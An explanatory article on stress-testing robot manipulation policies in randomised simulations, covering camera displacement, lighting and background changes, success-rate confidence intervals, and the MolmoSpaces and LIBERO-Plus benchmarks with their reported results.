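# Testing robot policies in randomised simulated scenes: camera position, appearance and sensor noise

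## How a randomised test of a robot policy works

A robot policy is a learned model that turns camera images and joint readings, often together with a written instruction, into the movements of a robot. Researchers do much of their testing in simulators, where resetting an arm takes almost no effort. The simulator sets up a task such as closing a box, and the policy attempts it repeatedly. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the researchers report the share of rollouts that succeed.

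A conventional benchmark keeps the camera, lighting and tabletop fixed, and engineers usually train the policy on demonstrations from that same arrangement. A high score is therefore rather weak evidence that the policy will work in a laboratory where someone has moved the camera slightly. In *Action-to-Action Flow Matching*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies by six methods to close a simulated box. The policies succeeded in 86 to 100% of rollouts under the training conditions, but in only 0 to 38% with new backgrounds, new lighting and a displaced camera. Researchers use randomised testing to look for such failures. The simulator randomly draws new conditions for each rollout, and the researchers record how success varies with them.

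Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers take a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further to output robot actions. A common setup gives the policy two views, one from an external camera beside the robot that overlooks the table and one from a wrist camera mounted on the robot's hand. A camera's extrinsics are its position and orientation relative to the robot or the scene, which change if someone knocks the tripod. Its intrinsics are properties of the camera itself, such as focal length and lens distortion. Replacing the webcam with another model changes the intrinsics and probably the extrinsics too, because people rarely mount the new camera in exactly the same position.

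Randomisation often treats the external and wrist cameras differently. *PRISM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes from a single image of a workspace, and only the external camera's viewpoint can be randomised. The wrist camera is rigidly fixed to the hand and moves with the arm, so the random variations don't include a bent wrist mount.

### From random training to random testing

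Domain randomisation, the practice of drawing simulator settings at random instead of fixing them, began as a training method. Write ξ for the full list of settings of one simulated scene: the texture of the table, the number of lamps, the height of the camera and so on. Let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the simulator draws these settings, θ the adjustable weights of the policy, and L(θ, ξ) the loss that a policy with weights θ incurs on average in a scene with settings ξ. Ordinary training minimises L at one fixed ξ. Training with domain randomisation looks for the θ that minimises

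E[ L(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Researchers hope the resulting policy will work on a real robot with no further training. To reasonably expect this, p(ξ) should cover the real conditions, which means it has to put some probability near ξ*, the value that describes the real room. *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation* (2019) argues that once the training distribution is extremely wide, the statistics of real images should roughly fall within it.

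Even when a test covers a wide range of scenes, the average loss can be low while the loss is high for some rarely drawn settings. The test is also limited to what the simulator has settings for. If it has no setting for a smeared lens, for example, no value of ξ describes one.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on finding an object on a table from one image, a step that comes before grasping. They rendered scenes with deliberately unrealistic textures (flat colours, gradients, checker patterns), up to ten distracting objects, random lights and random image noise. The simulator also placed the camera anywhere in a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around a starting point that roughly matched the real camera, aimed it at a fixed point on the table, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in each direction and scaled the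 field of view by up to 5%. The researchers then tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects, taken from 70 to 105 cm away. The networks had trained without any photograph of the real table, and they located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm.

Despite this striking result, the real photographs were clearly not just another draw from p(ξ) for the network, because its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Accuracy was at least somewhat sensitive to camera randomisation in training, which fits the idea that this randomisation made up for imprecise camera placement. It was insensitive to random image noise. The real camera stood still for all 480 photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the network would have been if the camera had moved between them.

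*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes randomly varying the camera's angle, location and field of view around default values, because camera extrinsics are often poorly calibrated. The textures of the robot, table, walls and floor also vary. The objects keep their textures because the tasks depend on telling colours apart, and random changes could make the tasks unsolvable.

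Choosing p(ξ) by hand involves a lot of guesswork. A range that is too narrow excludes the real room, and one that is too wide can make the task impossible to learn. In 2019, OpenAI addressed this with automatic domain randomisation, which it used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training starts in a single fixed environment. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. This measurement is already a test of the policy, although OpenAI used it only to steer the training.

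A randomised test uses the scene generator from randomised training but keeps the policy's weights fixed. The simulator draws scene settings ξ from p(ξ), and the quantity of interest is S(ξ), the probability that the policy succeeds under those settings. Averaging S(ξ) over p(ξ) gives an overall success rate. A sweep varies one or more settings over a stated range and shows where the success rate falls below its value in the nominal condition, where nothing is perturbed. How to interpret either result depends on how the developers trained the policy. If they trained it on the same p(ξ), the test mainly checks that the training worked. If they trained it only in the nominal condition, the test measures its behaviour outside the training range.

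### One rollout, step by step

Training and testing can use the same methods to randomise scenes, so papers about generating training data are a fair guide to plausible ranges. Several of the ranges below come from such papers.

The simulator first builds a scene, either from a hand-made layout or automatically. *SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates robot demonstrations, builds its scenes automatically. It draws objects from a library, gives each a random place on the table in a stable orientation, and redraws any object that overlaps another. It also varies the table height over a range of 5 cm.

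The camera pose comes next. Zhu and colleagues place the external camera 0.8 to 1.4 m from the centre of the table, up to 20° to either side and at an elevation of 15 to 50°. In the box-closing test, Jia and colleagues shift the camera by up to 20 cm sideways or lengthways and up to 10 cm upwards, with every value in the range equally likely.

Some draws are useless, for instance when the camera faces away from the robot. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Calibration Enables World Models as Zero-Shot Simulators*, reject such draws when making training videos for *SyncWorld*, a world model (a network that predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions). They draw camera poses around the default one, some of them on an arc around the starting position, and add small changes in pitch, roll and yaw. They accept a pose only if the gripper is visible in the segmentation mask,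 an image in which the simulator labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. By default, the program makes up to 150 attempts.

Rejecting camera views that don't show the gripper is reasonable, because a failure with the robot out of frame is not very informative. But the accepted views then follow p(ξ) restricted to views that show the gripper, so a success rate measured on them applies only to such views. A real camera that gets bumped may end up with a view the rule would have rejected. The rule also doesn't ensure that the target object is visible.

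The simulator then randomly chooses the scene's appearance. Zhu and colleagues use 3,122 wall variants, 89 tables and 5 floors, with a dome light of 1,500 to 4,000 nits (a unit of brightness) that can come from any compass direction and has a random tint. They split the backgrounds into training and test sets, so the policy is tested on backgrounds it did not see in training. Jia and colleagues vary the colour temperature of the lamps from 2,500 to 6,500 kelvin, roughly from a warm bulb to daylight, and tilt the ceiling lights by up to 15°.

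Once the scene is set up, the simulator renders an image from each camera. Noise and blur are added after rendering because they arise in the sensor, not in the room. Yang and colleagues' training data uses random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, plus Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to pixel values independently. The sampled settings can stay fixed for the whole rollout, or the simulator can redraw some of them at every frame.

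The policy then receives the images and joint readings, outputs a short sequence of actions, and receives new images once the simulator has carried them out. The length of that sequence affects robustness, because the policy cannot correct a misjudgement until the new images arrive. When Yang and colleagues run π0, a policy that takes images and a written instruction, the simulated robot performs 16 actions between one set of images and the next.

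At the end of each rollout, a fixed rule converts the state of the simulator into success or failure. For picking up an object, Zhu and colleagues require a lift of at least 15 cm with a fingertip still in contact. For placing it, the centre of the object must be inside the bounding box of the container. These rules are crude, but they apply equally to every rollout. A mug that lands upside down in a basket passes, for example, unless the task also prescribes an orientation. It is also useful to store ξ with the outcome. The data files of Ko and colleagues record the camera poses, object poses and background texture of every episode, which is enough to rebuild the scene. In a test, such a record lets a researcher replay a failure with a single setting changed.

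### What a displaced camera does to the image

Moving a camera by a few centimetres can shift an object in its image by tens of pixels. In the simplest camera model, an object X metres to the side of the viewing axis and Z metres away appears f · X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 600, an image 640 pixels wide has a field of view of about 56°. If an object is 1 m away in the middle of the view, moving the camera 5 cm sideways without turning it shifts the object by 600 × 0.05 / 1 = 30 pixels. Turning the camera by 5° without moving it shifts the object by 600 × tan 5°, or about 52 pixels.

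Suppose a policy trained with a fixed camera has learned a fixed rule for converting pixels into positions on the table. At a distance of 1 m, each pixel corresponds to 1/600 m, or about 1.7 mm, so if the camera moves, the hand misses by about that much for every pixel the image shifts.

| Change to the camera | Shift in the image | Reaching error at 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm sideways | 30 pixels | 5 cm |
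| 5° turn | about 52 pixels | 8.7 cm |
| 1° turn | about 10 pixels | 1.7 cm |
| Focal length 5% longer, object 20 cm off the viewing axis | 6 pixels | 1 cm |

A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1.5 cm to spare on either side of an object 5 cm wide. Turning the camera by one degree uses up that margin, and a person looking at the tripod would probably not notice the turn. The sideways move causes a 5 cm error at any distance, but the error from the 5° turn grows from 4.4 cm at half a metre to 17.5 cm at two metres.

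Camera ranges from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. Tobin and colleagues aimed the camera back at the table after each move, which keeps the objects near the middle of the image. Without re-aiming, a 20 cm shift would move an object 1 m away by 120 pixels. An orbit around the centre of the table, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, keeps an object at that centre in the same place in the image but rotates everything else. Swinging the camera by 20° changes the image in the same way as rotating the scene by 20° under a fixed camera, so the fixed rule misplaces an object 15 cm from the centre by about 5 cm.

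The table describes a policy that relies only on absolute pixel position. Real policies may be less sensitive to camera movement. The gripper is usually in the image too, and when the camera moves, the gripper and object shift together if they are at similar distances from it. A policy that steers by the gap between them can tolerate considerable camera movement. A wrist camera helps further because its position relative to the hand is fixed. How much a given policy relies on absolute pixel position has to be measured.

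### One factor at a time, or all at once

A one-factor sweep varies a single setting, such as camera height, and keeps everything else at the nominal condition, so any fall in success can be attributed to that setting. A joint sweep varies several settings together. This is closer to real use, where moving to a new room changes the light, background and camera at once, and it can expose combinations that lower success more than the separate effects would suggest.

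With seven factors at five values each and 50 rollouts per condition, one-factor sweeps take 1,750 rollouts. The complete grid has 78,125 combinations and would take about 3.9 million. Joint tests therefore sample combinations at random, which makes their results depend on the shape of the distribution. Zhu and colleagues draw the camera's sideways angle from a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, so only about 6% of draws are more than 15° off centre. A uniform distribution over the same 40° range would put 25% there. A policy that fails at wide angles would therefore get a better average with the triangular distribution, even though the reported range would be the same.

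Jia and colleagues use an intermediate design in which each level keeps the previous level's disturbances and adds one. Their own method, which generates actions starting from the robot's recent movements instead of from random noise, succeeded in 100% of rollouts under the training conditions. Its success rate fell to 38% with new backgrounds, then was 42% when new lighting was added and 38% when camera shifts were added as well. The five other methods fell to between 0 and 8% with new backgrounds alone.

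The four-percentage-point drop in these figures is an unreliable estimate of the effect of moving the camera alone. Many of the rollouts that a displaced camera might have spoiled had already failed because of the background, and the scores of the five weaker methods could fall almost no further. Isolating the camera's effect requires a run with the original background, the original lighting and a moved camera, which a cumulative design does not include.

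The effect of appearance is easier to isolate when the scenes are otherwise identical. To produce training data, Ko and colleagues replay one recorded robot motion under ten different backgrounds while keeping every physical detail fixed. A test can keep the starting positions fixed and change only the appearance, but it cannot fix the motion, because the policy reacts to the camera images.

### How far to trust a success rate

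A success rate is an estimate from a finite number of rollouts, and in robotics that number is often small. The usual textbook margin of error breaks down at the extremes: for ten successes in ten rollouts it comes out as zero, as if the policy could never fail. The Wilson interval behaves better. For an observed rate r in n rollouts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

( r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

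When every rollout succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + z²). For ten successes in ten rollouts, that is 10 / 13.84. The interval therefore runs from about 72% to 100%, so a perfect score is still consistent with a policy that fails one time in four.

Tests on real robots often use ten trials. Jia and colleagues report a 100% success rate from ten real trials. Ko and colleagues compare two policies over ten real trials each. The policy trained on an exact replica of the target scene succeeded in all ten, and the policy trained on looser variants of the scene succeeded in eight. The confidence interval for eight successes in ten trials is 49% to 94%, which overlaps widely with the interval for ten successes. If the policies were equally good and two of the twenty trials failed, both failures would come from the same policy almost half the time.

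Simulation makes it practical to run more rollouts, which narrows the interval around a success rate. At an observed rate of 90%, the interval is 60 to 98% with 10 rollouts, 79 to 96% with 50, and 87 to 92% with 500. The percentages in the box-closing test are all even numbers, which would fit 50 rollouts per condition. If so, the interval is 26 to 52% for the rate of 38% and 29 to 56% for the rate of 42%. The apparent gain from new lighting could then be due to chance, but the fall from 100% to 38% is far too large to be. A sweep has fewer rollouts per condition because it divides them among many conditions. If 1,000 rollouts are divided over seven factors at five values each, each condition gets about 28, and the interval for an observed rate of 50% is 33 to 67%.

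The formula also assumes that rollouts are independent, but rollouts that share a scene are not. Five hundred rollouts in ten kitchens give a precise estimate for those ten kitchens and a much less precise one for kitchens in general. In the extreme case, where the kitchen alone determines the outcome, the 500 rollouts carry no more information than ten. Drawing many scenes and running each only once or twice avoids most of this problem. Running two policies on the same list of draws removes much of the luck from a comparison between them, because a hard camera angle then counts against both.

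## MolmoSpaces: 230,000 generated and hand-made scenes

Spreading rollouts widely takes thousands of scenes, far more than most teams could furnish by hand. Procedural scene generation builds them automatically. A program chooses a room type, picks furniture and smaller objects from a library of 3D models, and looks for places where everything fits. In February 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MolmoSpaces, a collection of about 232,000 indoor scenes, nearly all made this way. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) divides the scenes into five sets.

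| Scene set | Scenes | Method | Objects per scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DigitalTwin | 1 | Manual copy of a real kitchen | 8 |
| Crafted | 120 | Hand-made single rooms | about 30 |
| Procedural | 12,000 | Rules | about 72 |
| Procedural-Obja | 110,000 | Rules, with a larger object library | about 105 |
| MultiType | 110,000 | Language model and search | about 150 |

A second count in the paper puts the last two sets at about 60 and 97 objects per scene. Only 121 of the scenes are hand-made, or roughly one in 1,900.

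### How a program furnishes a room

Most generators place objects by rejection sampling, as SkillWeaver does. They draw a random pose for each object and redraw it if the object overlaps another. *Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists this method for most of the generators it compares, including ProcTHOR, a 2022 program that builds multi-room houses.

Programs limit the number of retries, which makes crowded arrangements rarer in the finished collection than in the original distribution. If a random pose for the next object collides with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability qⁿ. Shang and colleagues allow ten retries, or eleven attempts in all. The program therefore fails in about one in 2,000 scenes on a surface where half of all poses collide, but in 31% of scenes where 90% of poses collide.

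The two rule-based sets in MolmoSpaces derive from ProcTHOR. For each category of object, the rules specify which rooms it belongs in, whether it stands in a corner, against a wall or in the middle of the floor, and whether a room may contain several. The original library, THOR, has about 1,600 models in 134 categories. For the Procedural-Obja set, Kim and colleagues added about 92,500 models from Objaverse, a large public library of 3D objects, without writing new placement rules. Their program matches each new category to the most similar THOR category by size, room type and meaning, then places the new objects by that category's rules, so goblets, if matched to cups, appear where cups do.

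The MultiType scenes come from an extended version of Holodeck, a 2024 system that combines a language model with a search program. Kim and colleagues draw a specification from 101 types of scene and 546 types of room, including classrooms, museums and cat cafés. In 90% of cases they also emphasise a particular style, such as the favourite waiting room of a vintage vinyl collector. These descriptions noticeably change the furniture and materials.

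The language model turns this specification into a list of objects and constraints, such as "against the wall". A depth-first search then chooses the coordinates. It puts the first object in a permitted place, moves on to the next, and backs up to try another position if a later object doesn't fit. Rows of identical desks are hard to place this way, so Kim and colleagues added a grid constraint. The solver lists the possible combinations of rows and columns, tries to fit each whole grid into the room, and scores the results by how well they satisfy the other constraints. It keeps the best grid and continues with the remaining objects. If no grid fits, it tries again with fewer desks.

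One version of the Holodeck prompt includes a preference for placing objects along the edge of the room, because this makes the room look more spacious. The solver also has a bias against blocking the path between doors. Both are small, sensible choices, but they affect every scene made with that prompt or solver.

### Settling, lifting and opening

A scene that looks fine in a still image can collapse once the simulator applies gravity. Kim and colleagues therefore let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, save the resulting positions, and run four tests in the MuJoCo simulator.

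The stability test continues the simulation and removes objects that keep jittering. The intersection test removes any loose object that overlaps a fixed one, and the smaller of any two loose objects that overlap. The lifting test pushes every loose object upwards and removes any that rises less than 5 cm and sits inside another object. The articulation test applies forces to the joints of doors, drawers and other moving parts. If a part cannot move through at least 70% of its range, the test removes the loose objects that are inside it or in its way.

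| Scene set | Stability | Lifting | Intersection | Articulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafted | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Procedural | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Procedural-Obja | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| MultiType | 94.9% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 65.2% |

The articulation pass rate of 65.2% in the MultiType scenes, which were made with a language model, is an outlier (the running text of the paper gives 63%), but most individual objects in those scenes may still work. Kim and colleagues describe the rates as shares of environments, and a MultiType scene has about 12 articulated objects, against about 7 in a Procedural house. If a scene passes only when all its objects pass, and the objects fail independently, 65.2% corresponds to 0.652^(1/12), or about 96.5% of individual objects, compared with 99.6% in the Procedural houses. A single door or drawer would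 then be roughly nine times as likely to fail in a MultiType scene as in a Procedural house.

These pass rates also depend on the simulator. When Kim and colleagues ran the stability test on a subset of scenes in Isaac Sim, between 92.5 and 95.9% passed. The hand-made rooms had the lowest rate, although all of them had passed in MuJoCo.

Filtering changes the distribution that a test samples. Rejecting a whole scene restricts p(ξ) to the accepted scenes, as with the camera views in the previous section. MolmoSpaces mostly deletes the offending object instead, which keeps the number of scenes the same but makes them tidier. This is clearly right for overlapping objects, because two solid objects in the same place are a simulator error and a failure there would reveal little about the policy. Deletion is harder to justify for blocked drawers. Kim and colleagues inspected the articulation failures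 by hand and attribute most of them to the layout, not to the physics engine, and real kitchens also have drawers that jam on a ladle and cupboards with a bin in front of them. A policy that cannot cope with these will probably do better in the filtered scenes than in a real home.

Kim and colleagues also filter before and after this step. Before generating anything, they cut a pool of 625,000 Objaverse models to about 129,000, dropping those with faults such as poor textures, implausible sizes or large files. Afterwards, they discard tasks that their standard robot arm and gripper cannot physically complete. They acknowledge that this may favour that gripper over others.

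There is still a strong case for some physical filtering. In *SAGE*, which presents a rival scene generator, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the original Holodeck on 30 bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Only 63.8% of objects stayed stable, and 22.0% collided. With their own generator, which tests the scene in a simulator after every change, 99.9% were stable and 1.9% collided. They used a lenient threshold, counting an object as unstable only if it moved more than 20 cm or turned more than 8° within 120 simulation steps. Without physical checks, a sizeable share of failed rollouts could come from objects that had already fallen over.

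### Sending the error back to the language model

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark for tabletop tasks, uses a generator that handles failures differently. A language model receives a theme such as "messy counter" and a catalogue of about 300 objects with their dimensions. It picks some of the objects and describes where each one goes using four relations: in a container, on another object, in a cluster around an anchor, or anywhere on the table.

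A spatial solver converts these relations into positions, starting with the objects that support others. It scatters the loose objects over the table, applies the relations, and pushes overlapping objects apart. If the number of collisions has not fallen for ten steps, it jitters everything and continues. To stack an object, it tries up to 20 positions on top of the supporting object. To place an object in a bowl or box, it divides the container's floor into a grid and uses the first free cell.

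The simulator then runs the scene for 300 steps under gravity, and any object that moves more than about 2 cm counts as unstable. The program writes an error message in plain English, for example that an apple fell off a plate and moved 15 cm. The language model uses this message to revise its plan, and the cycle repeats.

Feedback of this kind can keep objects that MolmoSpaces would remove, since the model might put the apple in a bowl. But the model can also pass the check by making the scene easier. Both methods produce scenes whose objects stay still, but neither guarantees that the remaining scenes are as messy as the theme suggests.

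Over 100 scenes, the RoboLab generator placed 27 objects per scene on average, compared with 14 for a simpler version that laid objects out on a grid without feedback. GPT-4.1 chose the RoboLab generator's images in 82% of comparisons. This is decent evidence that the scenes look more natural, but images alone cannot show whether the scenes make a good test. Yang and colleagues made the 120 tasks of RoboLab's benchmark by hand, so its headline scores do not depend on the generator.

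### Half a million scenes in 13 minutes

Slow scene generation used to be an obstacle. Shang and colleagues report that Infinigen, which generates detailed interiors, can take up to 10 minutes to make one living room. Their program, Sceniris, speeds up an older tool, Scene Synthesizer, which samples one pose at a time and checks it for collisions on the CPU. Sceniris samples poses for thousands of scenes at once, checks them together on a GPU, and resamples only the scenes that fail.

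The test scene contained a cabinet, an apple and a banana in the upper drawer. Sceniris produced 16,384 versions in 32 seconds, including loading time, while ten parallel copies of Scene Synthesizer took 39 seconds to produce 64. Counting only valid scenes, Sceniris was about 234 times as fast, and about 2,936 times as fast when the objects were already loaded. In a larger run, it generated 524,288 scenes in just under 13 minutes, but 22% of them were invalid because some object still collided after all its retries.

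These scenes all contain the same cabinet, apple and banana. That is fine for Sceniris, which is meant to randomise object positions, but it shows that a large number of scenes means little unless you know what varies between them.

### Eight tasks

MolmoSpaces-Bench, the benchmark built on the collection, has eight basic tasks with about 2,000 episodes each.

| Task | Condition for success |
| --- | --- |
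| Navigate to an object | Object in view and less than 1.5 m away, from a start 4 to 20 m away |
| Pick | Object lifted by at least 1 cm |
| Pick and place | Receptacle supports at least half of the object's weight |
| Pick and place by colour | Same, with several receptacles that differ only in colour |
| Pick and place next to | Object less than 5 cm from the receptacle, on the same surface |
| Open | Drawer, cabinet, fridge or microwave at least 15% open |
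| Close | Same fixtures, from half open to at most 15% open |
| Open a door | Door at least 67% open |

The placing tasks also limit how far the robot may push the receptacle. For picking, MolmoSpaces requires the robot to lift the object by only 1 cm, while Zhu and colleagues require 15 cm in SkillWeaver, so the two picking scores would not be comparable even in identical scenes.

A mobile robot handles navigation and doors, and a fixed Franka arm does the other tasks. Kim and colleagues test the policies without further training on the benchmark. Three of the manipulation policies are VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence: π0, π0-FAST and the newer π0.5. Their developers trained them mainly on data from real robots, and the versions tested here had extra training on DROID, a large dataset of real demonstrations recorded with a standard arm, gripper and cameras. The simulated arm reproduces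 that set-up. The fourth, CAP, consists of separate policies for picking, opening and closing. It uses only a wrist camera and a 3D point that shows where to make contact.

Results also depend on when the simulator checks for success. Kim and colleagues found that the π policies sometimes complete a task and then undo it before the episode ends. The policies also retry a lot. In successful picking episodes, π0 switched between grasping and releasing 4.6 times on average and π0.5 did so 2.7 times, so a strict time limit would hurt π0 more.

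### What happens when one condition changes

The simulated arm copies the DROID set-up, so Kim and colleagues can start close to the policies' training conditions and then change one at a time. They vary the lighting, the arm's starting position, the contact point, the view from each camera and the wording of the instruction.

Covering the cameras had the largest effect. The success rate of π0.5 fell to 2% with the wrist camera covered and to 20% with the external camera covered. The policy evidently gets most of what it needs for grasping from the wrist view, but it also usually fails without the external view. The experiment measures how much the policy depends on each view, but not how far a camera can move before the policy fails, because none of the perturbations moves a camera on its mount. RoboLab's tests with displaced cameras also suggest that the wrist view matters more.

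"Joint noise" in this study means starting the arm in a different position from the DROID default, not adding errors to the joint readings. π0.5 succeeded less often as the starting position moved away from the default. Some of this decline could come from a changed camera view, because the wrist camera moves with the hand and π0.5 relies heavily on its image. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has memorised a particular movement from a particular start.

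Changing the lighting intensity had little effect. Kim and colleagues think, plausibly, that this is because developers routinely alter the brightness and colour of training images, but they did not test a policy trained without such alterations. Changing the intensity is also a fairly mild lighting change, since it leaves the direction and number of lamps unchanged.

The point noise applies to CAP, which works from a contact point that the vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplies at the start of an episode. The researchers displace this point. CAP's results depended strongly on a good starting point. Unlike noise in a camera image, the displacement simulates a mistake by another model earlier in the chain, which could affect a robot even if its cameras had no noise.

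The wording of the instruction affected results even on a simple picking task. Kim and colleagues tried verbs that are rarer or more common in the DROID instructions. π0 came within 1% of π0.5 with common phrasing, but the gap was 14% otherwise. Judging by its name, the benchmark, Pick-MSProc-1k, probably has 1,000 episodes per phrasing. If so, the margin of error on the difference between two policies is at most about 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 1 point but not one of 14.

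Kim and colleagues conclude that the older policy's weakness lies in how it processes language, not in how it generates movements. This conclusion assumes that both policies learned from a similar distribution of DROID data, and the researchers tested it only for picking. Even without that assumption, a benchmark that uses a single fixed instruction could show either a substantial advance from π0 to π0.5 or almost none, depending on the wording.

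### Does the number of scenes measure diversity?

MolmoSpaces has far more scenes than earlier benchmarks, and its picking scores correlate strongly with results on real robots. However, it provides far fewer than 230,000 independent tests of a policy, because the benchmark draws on a validation set of just over 20,000 scenes and individual tasks use fewer. The navigation episodes take place in 679 houses. Kim and colleagues recommend the Crafted set for opening and closing tasks because its kitchens have many drawers and cabinets. The 2,000 episodes for those tasks therefore share at most 120 rooms.

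A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this sharing costs. If n rollouts are spread evenly over scenes with m rollouts each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts in the same scene, the effective number of independent rollouts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ were 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 2,000 navigation episodes would be equivalent to about 1,670 independent ones, and the 2,000 drawer episodes to about 780. Both are still enough for a precise average, provided that different scenes are independent of each other.

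The scenes are not entirely independent, because they share objects. According to Ai2's launch announcement, all 130,000 object models come from Objaverse and THOR. An average MultiType scene contains about 73 objects from THOR, which has only 1,600 models. Across 110,000 scenes, each THOR model therefore appears about 5,000 times on average (about a third less with the paper's lower object count). If a policy can't grasp a particular mug, the same failure will recur in thousands of rooms with different floor plans. The Objaverse models are much more varied, and each appears about 65 times.

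The mix of objects can determine which policy scores higher. π0.5 tends to grasp from above and does better on mugs and bowls, while CAP tends to grasp from the side and does better on bottles and apples. Including more bottles would favour CAP, however many kitchens the benchmark contains.

Appearance varies less than layout. MuJoCo can draw MolmoSpaces scenes with either of two renderers, and Isaac Sim and ManiSkill have their own, but a given test normally uses only one, so any quirk in how it draws shadows or metal appears in every scene. The standard camera set-up also uses DROID's lenses and positions in every scene, so a policy could be tested in thousands of rooms without facing an unfamiliar camera angle.

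SAGE comes closer to testing directly how a change of generator affects a policy. Xia and colleagues trained a policy to fetch a drink can and carry it to another table, using only scenes from their own generator. The policy succeeded in 46.0% of rollouts in new scenes from that generator, 39.1% in scenes from an imitation of a competing system, and 24.7% in scenes from an imitation of Holodeck. Each figure comes from only three scenes with 90 starting arrangements, so a single difficult room could account for much of the difference. The two imitations also lack physical checks, which may make their scenes harder for reasons other than being new to the policy. Even so, the success rate nearly halved in the Holodeck imitation, and testing on more scenes from the original generator would not have revealed that drop.

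## LIBERO-Plus: seven factors varied on one benchmark

MolmoSpaces puts policies in thousands of rooms but leaves the camera in its standard position. LIBERO-Plus instead keeps 40 tasks that the policies have already practised and changes the conditions around them. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm handles groceries and kitchenware. They form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and each task has 50 fixed starting arrangements.

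LIBERO itself no longer separates good policies from bad ones very well. Sawada and Kasahara (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* that several recent VLAs succeed in around 95% of rollouts or more, and so does MINERVA, a policy with only 0.54 million parameters. For comparison, OpenVLA, one of the larger VLAs, has about 7 billion.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models trained on LIBERO, varying seven factors one at a time. The final benchmark contains 10,030 tasks, each of which is one of the 40 original tasks with one condition changed.

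### What the simulator changes

| Factor | Changes | Stated range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Distance to the scene | 1.01 to 2.00 times the original |
| | Position on a sphere around the scene | 15 to 75° |
| | Direction in which it points | 2 to 10° |
| Robot start | Initial joint angles | Magnitude 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | Shadows on or off, no range for the others |
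| Background | Textures of the room and of the table or floor | 950 room textures |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target object | 416 possible extra objects |
| Language | Reworded instructions | Three kinds of rewording |
| Sensor noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog | Five severities |

Fei and colleagues count 21 components, although their appendix describes only 20. All the camera changes apply to the external camera. The wrist camera stays on its mount, and the appendix lists no lens changes.

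Some of these ranges are hard to interpret. The best guide to the lighting ranges is a set of example images in the supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus*, which are labelled with diffuse light settings from 0.375 to 1.218 and highlight settings from 0 to 1.

The joint range has no unit. If it means radians at each joint, then 0.5 is about 29°, and turning the base joint that far would move a hand half a metre from the base by about 25 cm. The example images are labelled with values of 3.19 to 3.55 for the overall size of the change, but if seven joints each move by at most 0.5 radians, the overall change can be at most 0.5 × √7, or about 1.3. The labels probably give the size of the whole list of joint angles, not of the change, because they are so close together.

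The final tasks are also not an even sample from these ranges. Fei and colleagues first generated 500 variants for each suite and factor, or 14,000 in total. They ran several models on them, removed variants that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the remaining components. This filtering keeps the benchmark difficult, but it means the scores don't estimate average success across the stated ranges. The single-factor results below appear to come from the unfiltered pool. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, scores 59.7% under camera changes in those results and 56.4% on the final benchmark.

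### What each factor costs

The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT is a successor to OpenVLA that outputs a whole sequence of continuous actions at once.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot start | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
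| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

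On average across the ten models, moving the camera lowers the success rate by 62 percentage points and changing the robot's starting position lowers it by 60. Sensor noise lowers it by 40 points, changes to layout and lighting by 30 each, language by 25 and background by 23. Five of the ten models descend from OpenVLA, so that family carries a lot of weight in these averages.

The individual rows vary more than the averages suggest. π0 and π0-FAST differ mainly in how they encode actions, yet π0-FAST loses 19 points under camera changes and π0 loses 78. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data with making both models more robust across several factors. That may hold for noise, but π0 also has the largest loss of any model when the arm starts in a different position, so varied training data didn't protect it there.

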